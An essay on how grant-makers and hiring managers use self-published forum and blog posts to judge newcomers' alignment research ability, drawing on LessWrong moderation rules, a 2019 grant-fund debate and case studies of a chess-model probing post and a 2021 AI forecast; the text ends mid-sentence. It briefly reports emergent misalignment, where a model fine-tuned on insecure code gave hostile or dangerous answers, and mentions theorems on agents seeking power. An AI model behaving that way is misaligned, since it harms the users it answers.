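# Blog Posts and Forum Writing as Evidence of Early-Career Alignment Research Ability

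## Posts, forums and the people who select new researchers

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, do what people intend. Researchers try to work out how a system could come to pursue the wrong goals, how people could detect this, and what training or oversight would prevent it.

Many people who want to enter the field have never published a paper in it, but they often have posts that they published themselves, without peer review, on a personal blog or on one of two forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Grant-makers, hiring managers and research mentors ("selectors" for short) read those posts to judge whether the writer could do research. They have some reason to look at the forums. Eli Rose, a grant-maker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), called the two forums the main place on the public internet for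 in-depth discussion of things like AI safety research agendas. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both forums, stood to benefit from this praise and reprinted it in a fundraising appeal in December 2025, though Rose also wrote that he felt no personal debt to the site.

Alignment work comes in two broad kinds, and the difference affects what a post can prove. Conceptual work proceeds mainly by argument, definition and mathematics. One example is *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Standard models of a rational agent put the agent outside the world it acts on, like a player in front of a video game. Garrabrant and Demski asked what goes wrong with those models when the agent is a piece of the world, too small to hold a full picture of it and built from parts it can alter. They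 stated several unsolved problems more precisely, without running experiments.

Empirical work consists mainly of running experiments on AI models. In one well-known case, researchers further trained a language model on code with security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers were hostile or dangerous. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and Lightcone lists it among the subjects discussed heavily on LessWrong in 2025.

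### Where posts appear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 for readers of his long series of blog posts on how to reason well. According to LessWrong's guide for new users, he also hoped that better reasoning would help people think about AI. AI has since become one of the site's main subjects.

Anyone may submit a post, but moderators read each new user's first post and first comment before publication and reject some. They want a clear introduction, some awareness of what others on the site have already argued, and no elementary reasoning mistakes, and they set a higher bar when the topic is AI. First-time writers may not submit AI-generated text. Moderators list rejected pieces on a public page, without usernames, so that others can check their decisions. New accounts can initially make only one post a week and three comments a day, and this limit loosens as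 users gain karma, a score based on other users' votes. After their first few submissions, authors in good standing can publish without prior review.

In the first weeks of checking every new comment, a LessWrong moderator reported rejecting about nine a day, while two or three a day from fairly new users met the standard. Lightcone later reported that new content had more than tripled over 2025, with 748 posts in November alone. The moderators' criteria don't require them to check proofs or rerun experiments, so when a newcomer's first post appears on the site, a selector can infer little more than that a moderator found it readable and relevant.

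The message LessWrong shows to people about to write a first post describes the site as "somewhere in between a forum and a university or academic journal" and compares the post to a university application. Some users disliked this, and one said it would make him delay a first post for too long. The moderator who wrote the message also worried that the people most likely to take it to heart might be the ones more likely to have written something good.

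The LessWrong team launched the narrower Alignment Forum in 2018 for researchers who work on alignment, and the two sites share their code and database. Only members may post there directly. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, there were about 50 to 100 members in 2021, and a professional job in alignment was not enough to become one. Several existing members first had to be excited about a person's work. In reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator confirmed that the team accepts almost no applications and prefers to invite people on its own initiative.

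Non-members can get a post onto the Alignment Forum in two ways. They can publish it on LessWrong, where a member or administrator may promote it, or submit it to the Alignment Forum directly. A direct submission appears on LessWrong immediately, and the Alignment Forum decides within three days whether to accept it. Rejected authors get at least a sentence of explanation. So when a non-member's post appears on the Alignment Forum, someone with standing in the field has selected it. That is a real filter, though it may rest on one person's opinion.

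Nobody screens the posts on a personal blog, and the author can rewrite or delete them later. Many bloggers also copy their posts to LessWrong. The moderators accept this without much enthusiasm because they think many of these posts are written without regard for the site's readers or what those readers have already discussed.

### Preprints and papers

A preprint is a research paper that its authors put online before referees have read it. The best-known preprint server is arXiv, which holds nearly 3 million manuscripts, mainly in computer science, physics and mathematics. Its moderators check that a submission belongs to a scientific subject and looks like scholarship, but they do not referee it. In peer review, an editor or conference sends the paper to specialists, who write reports on it, and the authors have to satisfy them. This can take months.

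The founders of the Alignment Forum thought that a good website could do much of this job faster. They listed immediate publication among its advantages, along with "distributed rating of quality", which they described as peer review. That comparison overrates forum voting, because a referee has to read the whole paper and defend a verdict to an editor, while a forum user can vote after two paragraphs without giving a reason. However, selectors can read the comments on a post and the author's replies, whereas referees' reports are often secret.

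Posting a preprint on arXiv has become harder for newcomers, even those with a university address. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, whereas an email address from a reputable institution used to be enough (Jones, 2026). arXiv introduced the rule to limit a surge of fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated. Endorsers vouch only that the paper and its author belong in the field, not that the paper is correct, but a newcomer still has to know someone who can endorse. arXiv also now requires computer science review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. According to The Decoder, such papers were never on arXiv's official list of accepted types, but moderators used to admit them at their discretion. The change affects conceptual researchers more than experimental ones, because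 a conceptual essay by an unknown author looks a lot like a position paper.

### Why a newcomer has posts and no papers

Even when a route to publication is open, a paper takes a long time. Someone has to find a question, run the experiments or prove the theorem, write it up, submit it, wait, and often revise and resubmit. An empirical paper also tends to need several people, one of whom can pay for the computing. Beginners in most sciences get this support from a supervisor. A physics student who becomes interested in alignment in her final year has no supervisor in the subject. She may have a course project or a research proposal, but arXiv's moderators may decline work of that kind.

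Much less is required of a forum post. The Alignment Forum's rule of thumb is that a thought worth mentioning to a colleague in the lab is worth posting, and it advises beginners to read a few introductory series and then write up their thoughts on LessWrong to get feedback. One commenter who arrived in late 2021 took the reading list "quite seriously/literally" and started with *Embedded Agency* because it was listed first, but found it a confusing introduction.

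There is also an audience for work that a beginner can manage, such as a careful summary of somebody else's research, which might take a week or two. When the AI Alignment Forum was new, its team asked 34 early users how often they would like to see various kinds of post, on a scale where 3 meant once every month or two and 4 meant once every week or two. Attempts to explain or summarise existing alignment research averaged 3.7, while clever technical ideas with no bearing on alignment averaged 2.2, according to the forum's *Welcome and FAQ*.

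Having posts but no papers in the first year or two is only weak evidence against a candidate, because most beginners, strong or weak, are in that position. A selector who wants to tell them apart has to look at what the posts contain.

### Research judgment

Selectors hope to find research judgment in this writing, meaning skill at choosing questions worth asking, picking a method that could answer them, and telling when a result is wrong. Suppose a student trains a program to detect when a language model is lying, and it is right 95% of the time. If she has good judgment, she doubts that number and checks whether the lies in her data are longer than the true statements. She finds that they are, and realises that her program has learned to measure length. She may also have asked before starting whether a detector that works on lies the model was instructed to tell would also work on lies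 it tells without being instructed to.

Such judgment is hard to observe, partly because the proof of it comes late. Einstein traced special relativity back to a puzzle about chasing a beam of light that had occurred to him at sixteen, ten years before he published the theory. A funder assessing him halfway through those ten years would have had very little to go on. Alignment adds another difficulty, since part of the work concerns systems more capable than any that researchers can study now. Experienced people in the field also disagree about what progress would look like. Some think most experiments on current models avoid the hard part of the problem, and others find that view badly overconfident. Two equally knowledgeable selectors could therefore disagree about whether a finished project had been a good one to choose.

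Credit is also hard to assign, because most results have several authors and the person who saw which question to ask may not be listed first. Lightcone's fundraising appeal includes unusually frank estimates of its own share. In 2025 the organisation built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, written by another team, of how AI might develop over a few years. Lightcone claims around 30% of the credit for the scenario's impact and gives the writers the rest. For a book launch it helped with the same year, it claims about 7%, "if you forced me to put a number on it". These are guesses by people who were involved. A selector who sees a candidate's name fourth in a list of eight authors has far less information, and a reference letter helps only if its writer was close to the work and is candid about it. A post by a single author avoids this problem.

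### Signs and samples

Selectors in other fields face a version of the same difficulty. Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, distinguish between samples, which are pieces of the work the job requires, and signs, which only correlate with doing the job well. A driving test is a sample, because the examiner watches the candidate join a busy road. Answers to a questionnaire about how long candidates have held a licence or whether they consider themselves careful are signs. They are still worth something, since good drivers may well answer differently from bad ones.

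A sample requires a shorter inference from the examiner and is harder for the candidate to fake, but it can still mislead. A driving test lasts less than an hour, and the candidate knows that somebody is watching. If it took place in an empty car park, it wouldn't show how the candidate drives in traffic.

One LessWrong user, defending the high standard for first posts, compared them to orchestra auditions. An audition is nearly a pure sample of the work, because playing the instrument is the job. Whether the comparison fits a post depends on the job and on which part of the post the selector is looking at. Conceptual researchers produce written arguments, so an argument worked out in a post is a sample of their work. An essay about the dangers of AI by someone who wants a job training models is closer to a questionnaire answer than to a work sample.

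Most posts contain some of each, and the signs are usually quicker to take in. Readers notice fluency, meaning how easily a text reads regardless of its content's worth, within a paragraph. The karma score takes a second to read, but LessWrong simply advises voters to upvote what they want to see more of, and some users' votes count for more than others'. House style, meaning the vocabulary, hedging and layout typical of the two forums, can look like rigour to a reader who shares it. LessWrong's guide, for instance, recommends "I think there's a 1% chance or lower of it happening" over "extremely unlikely", and a writer can adopt that habit in an afternoon without getting any better at estimating the chance.

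## When selectors look at posts, and who has none to show

Suppose a software engineer runs an experiment on a language model in her spare time, posts the results on LessWrong in March and applies for a research job in September. A researcher might read the post in April and remember her name. In September a recruiter might open the link in her application and decide to read the rest. If the researcher from April works there, he can tell his colleagues what he thought of the experiment, and her interviewer can ask why she tried it on only one model. It is also possible that nobody opens the link.

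### From a post to an interview

On its recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, advises applicants to put interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source contributions at the top of their résumés. The company says it cares about what people can do rather than where they learned it, and that about half of its technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning. This advice is for technical applicants in general, not alignment researchers in particular, and it leaves open how far a good post could make up for a thin résumé. A post may also get someone an interview but not help them in it, since technical applicants have to write code live.

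Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies what goes on inside AI models, went further in his September 2025 advice to people entering the field. He called public research output a newcomer's best credential for a job, a PhD or informal mentorship. He thought good work counted equally whether it came from a prestigious PhD programme or from somebody working alone. He did not mainly mean blog posts, which he put at the informal end of a range that runs through arXiv preprints and workshop papers to conference papers. In his view, a good post needs little extra work to become a preprint, which other people recognise as research much more easily. arXiv's new endorsement rule has since made it harder to post one.

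Nanda values evidence that is hard to fake because a hiring manager knows little about the applicants, who all try to look like a perfect fit, and has to bet on one of them. He wrote that the custom, especially in the US, is for referees "to basically lie", so he gives a reference letter little weight unless he understands the culture it comes from or, better, trusts the person who wrote it. Finished public projects can also help a manager judge an applicant's productivity, which Nanda finds very hard to do in an interview. If the record is good enough, he thinks, the interviews may only have to rule out red flags and confirm that the person can write code and run experiments well.

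Engineering skill is harder to show in public. Nanda listed a lack of it among the most common reasons his team turns down researchers who otherwise look promising. He meant the ability to work in a large company's complicated codebase while hundreds of others are changing it, as well as to put together a quick experiment. A short blog post doesn't show that someone can work in such a codebase.

When strangers email to ask him to be their mentor, he replies almost by reflex that they should apply to his group at MATS, a programme in which newcomers spend several months on a research project under someone more experienced. He either answers other emails at once or never looks at them again. He therefore advises asking a clear question that the recipient can answer quickly, putting the most impressive facts about oneself in the first sentence or two, and linking to a longer document with the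 details.

He also likes to see that the sender has engaged with the recipient's own work. An intelligent remark about a paper used to be a fair sign of that, but a chatbot can now write one. Nanda thought that research building on the paper still took a fair amount of effort, and that a link to it was very flattering. He recommended writing to a paper's first author, who is usually more junior and less busy than the famous person listed last. The engineer with the LessWrong post would probably do better to send it to whoever invented the method she used than to the best-known person in the field.

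A post gives the interviewer and the candidate something to discuss. The interviewer can ask why the candidate chose that dataset, what he tried first, and which result he trusts least, whereas she would learn little by asking about a degree certificate. Someone who did the work can usually talk about it for an hour. A post can also count against its author. Nanda says he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, and poorly of people who pretend their results are better than they are.

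### The 2019 argument about who got grants

Selectors more often give general advice than explain individual choices, but the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published their reasons for each grant. The fund made thirteen grants, worth $439,197 in all, in the third quarter of 2019. It pays for projects meant to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future and belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Each manager could enter a vote and a suggested sum for every application in a shared spreadsheet, and any manager could veto a grant. An applicant therefore needed strong support from one manager and no determined opposition from the others. The manager who most favored a grant usually wrote the public explanation.

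One of the managers, Oliver Habryka, also worked on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and he took posts seriously. In a note attached to the grants, he wrote that much of technical academia rewards people for making their work look impressive and hard to follow, mostly by adding mathematics. He quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that a paper on interruptibility, the problem of building AI systems that people can safely halt, had to drop its caveats and any mention of what remained unsolved to get into a mainstream journal. Habryka named *Embedded Agency* and several posts by DeepMind researchers as examples of work with the right amount of formalism. A selector with that outlook may rank a post above a polished paper if only the post's author points out where the argument breaks down.

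A commenter who had looked at the fund's April and August rounds could find little or no online presence for most of the people who had received individual grants for AI safety research. The only exceptions were Alex Turner and David Manheim, though others might have been writing under pseudonyms. The commenter would have been most excited to fund people who left interesting posts and comments on LessWrong, such as John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes, Ofer G., Morgan Sinclaire and Evan Hubinger.

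The commenter suggested five explanations. Perhaps people who write on LessWrong weren't applying. People from private circles might be better researchers, or they might just have better credentials, such as a Hertz Fellowship or success in maths contests. The managers might be more receptive to people they met offline, where networking is also easier, or they might not follow online discussions closely.

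A fund manager, apparently Habryka (another participant deferred to "Habryka's comment"), replied that the main reason was the lack of applications. He shared the commenter's enthusiasm for people who discuss alignment online and was usually quite excited when one of them applied, but relatively few did. He added that he and the commenter might disagree somewhat about which online contributions were a sign of competence. Some of the grantees had come to the fund because another manager, Alex Zhu, had networked a lot among people interested in alignment. The first manager admitted that this method selected for slightly different things, but it still seemed pretty good to him when so few online writers applied.

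One of the five people on the commenter's list also replied, evidently Sinclaire, since the reply discussed the other four in the third person. Sinclaire had applied in the previous round without much effort or much need for the money, and had said so on the form. The fund declined the application. Sinclaire had no public posts or references then, and still had no references at the time of the discussion because Sinclaire didn't know many researchers. Sinclaire suspected that this was common. Isolated people have to post to get the feedback that others can get from colleagues, so people who post may be somewhat less likely to have anyone to vouch for them.

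Sinclaire didn't think this effect was large, but even a modest one would matter to a fund that relies on references, because the fund would turn away some of the people who had used posts to make up for having no contacts. Others on the list may not have needed a grant. Sinclaire believed that Hubinger was already working with Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, at OpenAI. Some people also enjoy the discussion without wanting a new career. Years later, a reader who thanked Nanda for his advice planned to keep learning and engaging with the field online, but would probably not apply to his programme because of childcare.

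Jan Kulveit, another commenter, disagreed with the premise. He said that most alignment researchers wrote little or nothing on the two forums, so anyone who followed only LessWrong would have a somewhat distorted picture of the field. He thought the people one meets at private research retreats, or as visitors to places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were better on average than the people who post and comment about AI safety on LessWrong. He agreed that the best LessWrong contributors weren't applying, but doubted that the managers were neglecting online writers, because he expected Habryka to favour people who like using LessWrong over equally good researchers who don't.

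Kulveit's comparison is weaker evidence against posts than it seems. The guests at a private retreat had already been chosen, whereas anyone can comment on LessWrong, so the averages would differ even if the best twenty people in each group were equally good. A selector needs to know whether a particular applicant's posts are good, not how the average LessWrong user compares with the average retreat guest.

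The fund's explanations also support the commenter's suspicion about offline contact. Zhu wrote up four of the grants, declared a personal tie in three of them, and cited no post by any of the recipients. Stag Lynn, who received $23,000 to improve his technical skills, had lived with Zhu for about a month and a half. Alexander Siegenfeld, who received $20,000 for independent research, had been Zhu's friend since they were undergraduates at MIT. The head of the note-taking company Roam Research was a friend and former housemate. MIRI had offered an internship to the fourth recipient, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, and Zhu had talked to him at some length and admired his research taste.

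Zhu disclosed all of this, and Habryka added his own assessment of Lynn as a check. Someone who has shared a house with an applicant also knows useful things, such as whether he finishes what he starts. An applicant the selectors don't know can't offer that kind of evidence, however good her work is, but she can publish a post if she has an internet connection.

Credentials also counted. Habryka mentioned Lynn's results in mathematical olympiads and called success in such contests one of the best available predictors of who will make intellectual progress on the core problems of AI safety. That is a strong claim, because olympiad problems have known solutions and a time limit. They test whether someone can solve a hard problem that another person has chosen, but much of research judgment consists of choosing the problem.

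Of the five explanations, the shortage of applications has the best support, since the manager, Kulveit and, to some extent, Sinclaire all pointed to it, but none of them gave figures. A count of how many regular forum writers applied, and how many of those were funded, would have helped considerably to settle the question.

### A grant that began partly with posts

In its next round, the fund gave a grant to the first person on the commenter's list, John Wentworth. Habryka (2019), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, announced $30,000 for him to build a theory of abstraction for embedded agency, roughly a theory of how an embedded agent can get by with simplified descriptions of the world. Wentworth planned to test his ideas on real systems to find out quickly when they were wrong.

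Habryka gave several reasons for the grant. Wentworth had recently attended a MIRI summer programme, where researchers were excited by the directions he proposed, and several alignment researchers had strongly recommended him. Habryka said one of the main reasons was that Wentworth had been posting his ideas very actively on the Alignment Forum and several top researchers had replied with substantive and positive comments.

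That makes Wentworth's a documented case of posts helping someone get funded. Habryka mentioned who had replied to the posts and how seriously they had taken the ideas, but not Wentworth's karma or prose. The replies partly served as a reference letter. Unlike most reference letters, they were written without anyone asking for a reference, and anybody could read what the researchers were responding to. But Wentworth had met MIRI researchers that summer, and people are more likely to read and answer a post by someone they have met. A stranger who published the same posts might have waited longer for a reply.

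In the same round, the fund gave Elizabeth Van Nostrand $19,000 for a toolkit to help people quickly become competent in fields that lack clear methods. Habryka cited her long record of writing online about effective altruism and rationality, as well as her research for clients. Her project wasn't alignment research, but the fund similarly treated her writing as a track record.

Four others received money that round for research on AI, and Habryka mentioned no posts by any of them. Vojtěch Kovařík had done well in an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to a researcher there. Daniel Demski had worked with people at MIRI who spoke well of him. Joe Collman's grant rested mostly on referrals and testimonials. Tegan McCaslin had testimonials too, and she had sent the fund early drafts that Habryka found promising. So although posts clearly mattered to one decision that round,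 selectors relied more often on the word of people they trusted.

Stories like Wentworth's need some caution, because people hear about the successes. The fund published the names of the people it paid, but not of those it turned down. Someone who wrote a dozen careful posts, got no replies and went back to an accounting job is unlikely to appear in descriptions of how people enter the field. To find out how often posts lead to jobs, a researcher would have to list everyone who began posting about alignment in a given year and see where they were five years later. Even then, it would be unclear how much the posts had contributed. Wentworth was able enough to impress MIRI in person, and he might have got a grant without writing anything in public.

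### Why able people may have nothing to show

Somebody who once tried to assess a set of grantees by searching for them briefly on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum found that many had little internet presence. It was hard to tell whether they had produced nothing or had produced something and not posted it. A good candidate might not have posted their work for several ordinary reasons.

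Confidentiality is one reason a good researcher may have no posts to show. A researcher inside an AI company can't publish most of what she learns there without permission, and an engineer at a trading firm may have a contract that makes any public writing awkward. Non-profits can be secretive too. In the 2019 discussion, Sinclaire noted that MIRI had by then made non-disclosure its default. Someone could do two years of excellent work under such a rule and leave with nothing to link to. A former manager can vouch for her, but only to selectors who know and trust that manager.

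Sinclaire accepted MIRI's secrecy because the institute had explained its reasons and earned trust with earlier research, but was much less patient with individual researchers who posted none of their work, especially when someone else was funding it. Sinclaire argued that researchers owe it to each other to write up their work, hard as that is, because nobody can build on ideas that stay in private notes. This is a persuasive view of what a research community needs, but as a rule for choosing people it is too harsh on newcomers, who have had little chance to earn trust by other means and may have reasons for their silence that a selector can't see.

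Many people also have somewhere else to discuss their work. If Kulveit was right that most alignment researchers seldom posted, their ideas were presumably going into conversations, shared documents and workshops. A student whose group meets every week gets objections quickly and has little need to ask strangers for them. Not everyone has access to such groups. The commenter who started the 2019 discussion cited a lack of invitations, workshops too expensive to be worth the travel, and programmes whose entry rules excluded them. Selectors will therefore tend to miss well-connected people if they rely on posts, and isolated people if they rely on private acquaintance.

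Some people don't publish out of caution, because what alignment researchers learn about AI models can help others build stronger ones. Suppose someone looking for a way to monitor a model's reasoning notices that her method also makes training cheaper. If she thinks AI is already advancing too fast, she may show it to three people she trusts and publish nothing. Most beginners probably haven't found anything a large company would want, and people with no work to show can also say they can't share it. A selector can ask to see the work in confidence or talk to the people who have seen it.

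Lack of time is probably more common than any of these. Sinclaire described being a slow writer who found it laborious to turn a coherent idea into a finished post, which meant filling in what readers wouldn't know, noting caveats, checking earlier writing and thinking of likely objections. Someone with a full-time job and a small child may never finish those steps, but that doesn't make the idea worse. Good advice can also delay the first post. Nanda tells beginners to spend their first month learning the basics and the next two to four weeks on small throwaway projects, without worrying about write-ups. A newcomer who follows this plan could be noticeably better at research after several months and still have published nothing.

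Group work leaves some people without a post of their own. AI Safety Camp, where teams of newcomers work on research questions, applied to the fund in 2019 for its fourth run, with room for 25 to 30 people. The organisers listed two conference papers, several software projects and about ten blog posts among the results of earlier camps. Participants who wrote software may have learned as much as those who wrote posts, but they have less to show a selector who looks for essays.

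Finally, nearly all of this writing is in English. A researcher in Kraków who reads English papers easily may still need three evenings to write an introduction that a native speaker writes in one. She may also worry about how much help she can take from a language model, given LessWrong's rule on AI-generated first posts. Writing in a second language is less of a burden for an experimental post, where readers can follow much of the work in the code and charts, than for a conceptual one, where a clumsy sentence can look like confused thinking.

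Selectors can get around most of this by asking for work that isn't public. McCaslin sent the fund unpublished drafts, and Demski linked to a very rough working paper in his application. Many applicants to Nanda's MATS group who have no background in his field first spend a weekend on a small project, and Anthropic has its technical applicants write code while someone watches. These methods take more work for the selector than reading a post. Strangers have often already tested a public post in the comments, but the selector has to find the mistakes in a private draft herself or find an expert willing to spend an afternoon on it.

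## What a post can show about research judgment

A selector who reads a post can learn something about the author's judgment from how they chose the question, which other explanations they tested, and whether they made any claim definite enough to be wrong. She can also see how they handle the strongest objection, answer critics and correct mistakes. Each of these is useful evidence only to the extent that a weak author would struggle to imitate it.

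A post by Adam Karvonen, then a newcomer, has all of them. He trained a small language model to play chess over the Christmas break of 2023 and published the results on his blog and LessWrong in January. According to his CV, he had finished a computer science degree at Southern New Hampshire University the previous March. He ended the post by saying he was open to job offers.

### Choosing the question

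Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, started from a weakness in someone else's result. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a language model only to predict the next move in written records of Othello games, yet they could work out the state of the board from the numbers inside the model. They got this result with games made of random legal moves, but did poorly with games between human players. Karvonen thought this was a major limitation, because most of what people want models to learn, such as writing useful computer code, doesn't look like random legal moves.

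He guessed that the human games had failed because there were too few of them, about 130,000 compared with 20 million random ones. In chess he could get far more. He downloaded 16 million games from the public database of the chess site Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish play another 5 million. He considered adapting an existing model with billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), but dropped the idea almost immediately because of the cost. Instead he trained models with 25 and 50 million parameters from scratch, and after one day on four graphics cards he had a model that could play.

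Any author can notice that nobody has tried a method on a particular game. It is harder to spot a limitation that would make a well-known finding much less interesting, and then to find a version of the question that one person can answer over a holiday. But Karvonen shouldn't get all the credit, because people on LessWrong had already discussed what the poor results on human games might mean, and Neel Nanda had argued that models trained on games were good subjects for this kind of research. A beginner can also get a question from a mentor, and readers of the post may never know.

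The design also has a gap, because Karvonen changed both the game and the number of games. His success with chess is consistent with his guess about the data but doesn't test it. He could have tested it by training a chess model on only 130,000 human games and checking whether it failed as the Othello model had. An interviewer could ask him about this, but it isn't a reason to turn him down.

### Looking for other explanations

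After a day's training, the larger model played at about 1300 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Karvonen checked whether it had simply memorised its training games by comparing 100 games it had played with the training data. By the tenth turn, none of them matched a game in the data.

Karvonen used linear probes to test whether the model tracked the board. A linear probe is a simple formula that guesses something from the numbers inside a model, in this case whether a square is blank or which of the twelve kinds of chess piece is on it. If the probe guesses well, the model has probably computed the position itself, whereas a more complicated formula might be computing part of it. He also fitted probes to an untrained model, to see how well they would guess when the model had learned nothing about chess.

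That comparison led him to change one of his experiments. To test whether the model also estimated the players' strength, he used a probe to guess White's rating, and its average error was 150 points. This "seemed good at first glance", he wrote, but a probe on the untrained model had an average error of only 215. Most of the players had similar ratings, so even a poor guess was usually close. He switched to the easier task of telling players rated below 1516 from players rated above 2029. The probe on the trained model got 89% right, compared with 66% for the untrained one.

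Karvonen chose the second test after the first had disappointed him, and it leaves out the middle of the range, where most of the games were. But he reported both tests, so readers can allow for this. A weaker author might have published the error of 150 points without testing an untrained model, and few readers would have noticed the omission. Running a comparison that could undermine a good result takes time and some knowledge of how such results can mislead. An author who hopes to be hired also has a reason to leave the comparison out.

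### Claims definite enough to be wrong

Karvonen claimed that his probe identified 99.2% of squares correctly over 10,000 games, and he released his code, data and models so that others could check. If he had written only that language models may develop rich internal representations, nobody could have shown the claim to be false. Anyone can give a precise figure, but an author who publishes the code behind an invented or mistaken one risks being found out.

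A precise figure can still mislead. At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, so a probe that always guessed "blank" would be right at least half the time, and Karvonen's probes on untrained models scored about 71%. The 99.2% accuracy also came from a model trained on Stockfish's games. For the model of the same size trained on human games, which were the reason for the project, the figure was 98.6%. His conclusion holds with either figure, but the main text gives only the higher one, and the lower one appears only in a table near the end of the post.

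A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Karvonen's probe could classify 99.2% of squares correctly and still get only half of all boards completely right. With 64 squares and an error rate of 0.8%, the probe makes about one mistake for every two boards, and if those mistakes all fall on different boards, about half the boards contain one. The commenter asked Karvonen whether he had measured how many boards the probe got completely right, and he doesn't seem to have replied.

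### Objections, critics and corrections

The strongest objection to Karvonen's post is that a probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. Karvonen raised this himself and proposed to settle it by changing the model's internal representation of the board and checking whether its next moves were legal on the changed board. He wrote that he had run out of time to do this and had to get back to work. He still called his findings strong, which was a little generous without that experiment.

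Many posts end with a list of limitations, but a generic one like "a larger sample would help" shows little judgment because it applies to almost any study. To name the one experiment that could refute the main claim, an author has to understand how the claim could fail. A selector can also check later whether the author ran it. Karvonen did, and published the results in a second post in March 2024. That month he also wrote up the first post as a paper, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, listing his affiliation as "Independent". For the paper he tested the model in 1,000 games against Stockfish instead of 100, and the Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper.

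In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a reader questioned one of the newer experiments, in which Karvonen's model had done worse in games that started with 20 random moves. The reader suspected that a random opening might pull any player's results towards 50%, and suggested trying the same thing with an ordinary chess program. Karvonen then ran matches of 5,000 games between stronger and weaker settings of Stockfish. In one pairing, the stronger setting won 81.2% of the time with or without the random moves. In the other, its win rate rose from 65.5% to 72.8% with the random moves. Karvonen said he wasn't sure what to make of the results, and pointed out that the stronger side had always played White. The reader still found them useful, because the random openings hadn't had the general effect he had suspected.

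A reply with new data is better evidence of research judgment than thanks and a promise to look into the objection, because it takes an evening or more of work and the author can't prepare it before someone objects. An unanswered comment, like the one about whole boards, should count for much less, because authors miss comments and some stop checking after a week.

Karvonen also found a mistake of his own. His chart showed a suspicious number of draws against the middle levels of Stockfish. The model could read only 1,024 characters, or about 180 moves, and his code had counted every game still going at that point as a draw. When he had Stockfish assess those games, 77% turned out to be wins for Stockfish. He replaced the chart, linked to the old one, explained the error and apologised, adding that it did not change his estimate of the model's rating. Because this correction turned draws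 into losses for his own model, it is better evidence of conscientiousness than fixing a few typos, which an author can do just to look careful. However, only authors who have made a mistake and found it can offer this kind of evidence.

Some corrections concern the choice of question. In 2019 Alex Turner, one of the few grantees the 2019 commenter could find online, wrote *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which proves theorems about when the best strategy for an agent in a simplified mathematical world involves gaining power. In May 2023 he added a note at the top saying that he still thought the post beautiful and its narrow technical claims correct, but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do when developers train an AI system. Turner was withdrawing his view of why the proofs mattered, which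 is closer to what selectors mean by judgment than correcting an error that a referee might have found. A selector who read the post in 2019 couldn't have known he would do this.

### A post that people could grade later

Readers can eventually check whether definite claims about the future were right. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) tells a story about AI from 2022 to 2026, one year at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an account of 2022, assumed it had come true, and went on to 2023. He already worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, so he wasn't a complete beginner. Some of his claims were definite, for instance that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Others were as loose as "The hype is building." He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly, and challenged anyone who held this against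 him to show an equally detailed forecast of their own from 2021 that had done better.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and graded them. Going by the yearly figures, 19 were totally correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven totally incorrect (the grader added up two of the columns wrongly). As one would expect, the share of totally correct claims fell each year, from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to another forecaster.

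The grader also scored how difficult each claim had been, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something with no trend to go on. Without such a score, a weak author can build a good record by predicting what everybody expects. The claims the grader found most impressive included the one about the largest training run and the one that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024. Collier (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, admired the forecast as the grader did, but she counted the second claim as wrong, though it was one of the plainer ones, because some bigger models did appear that year.

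In the interview, Kokotajlo conceded several misses. He had expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did, and he had expected a wave of AI propaganda that "basically" didn't come, at least to the extent he had feared. He had also thought that developers would produce AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He said that his predictions about chips were too vague to judge properly. Scott Alexander, who worked with him on *AI 2027*, added another miss in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted. Alexander summed up the forecast with "He got it all right", but partly retracted this in the next sentence.

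It is a good record, but nobody in this group was both independent and thorough. Forecasts that look right also get more attention, and few people will have graded the other scenarios from 2021. A selector deciding that autumn could only have seen that Kokotajlo was willing to make claims that might prove wrong, and that he took criticism. When Katja Grace, another AI researcher, told him he had exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media, he added her point next to the original sentence instead of quietly rewriting it.

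He kept up the habit in later work. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, which he founded, reports that progress on quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. A newcomer who can't wait years to find out whether a prediction was right can get a quicker answer by publishing a guess about an experiment before running it. The guess is worth most if someone else expects a different result.

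### How much one good post should change a selector's mind

A post can have every one of these features and still come from a weak candidate, so a selector needs some way to decide how much weight to give it. Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability when new evidence comes in. In this case it can be written as:

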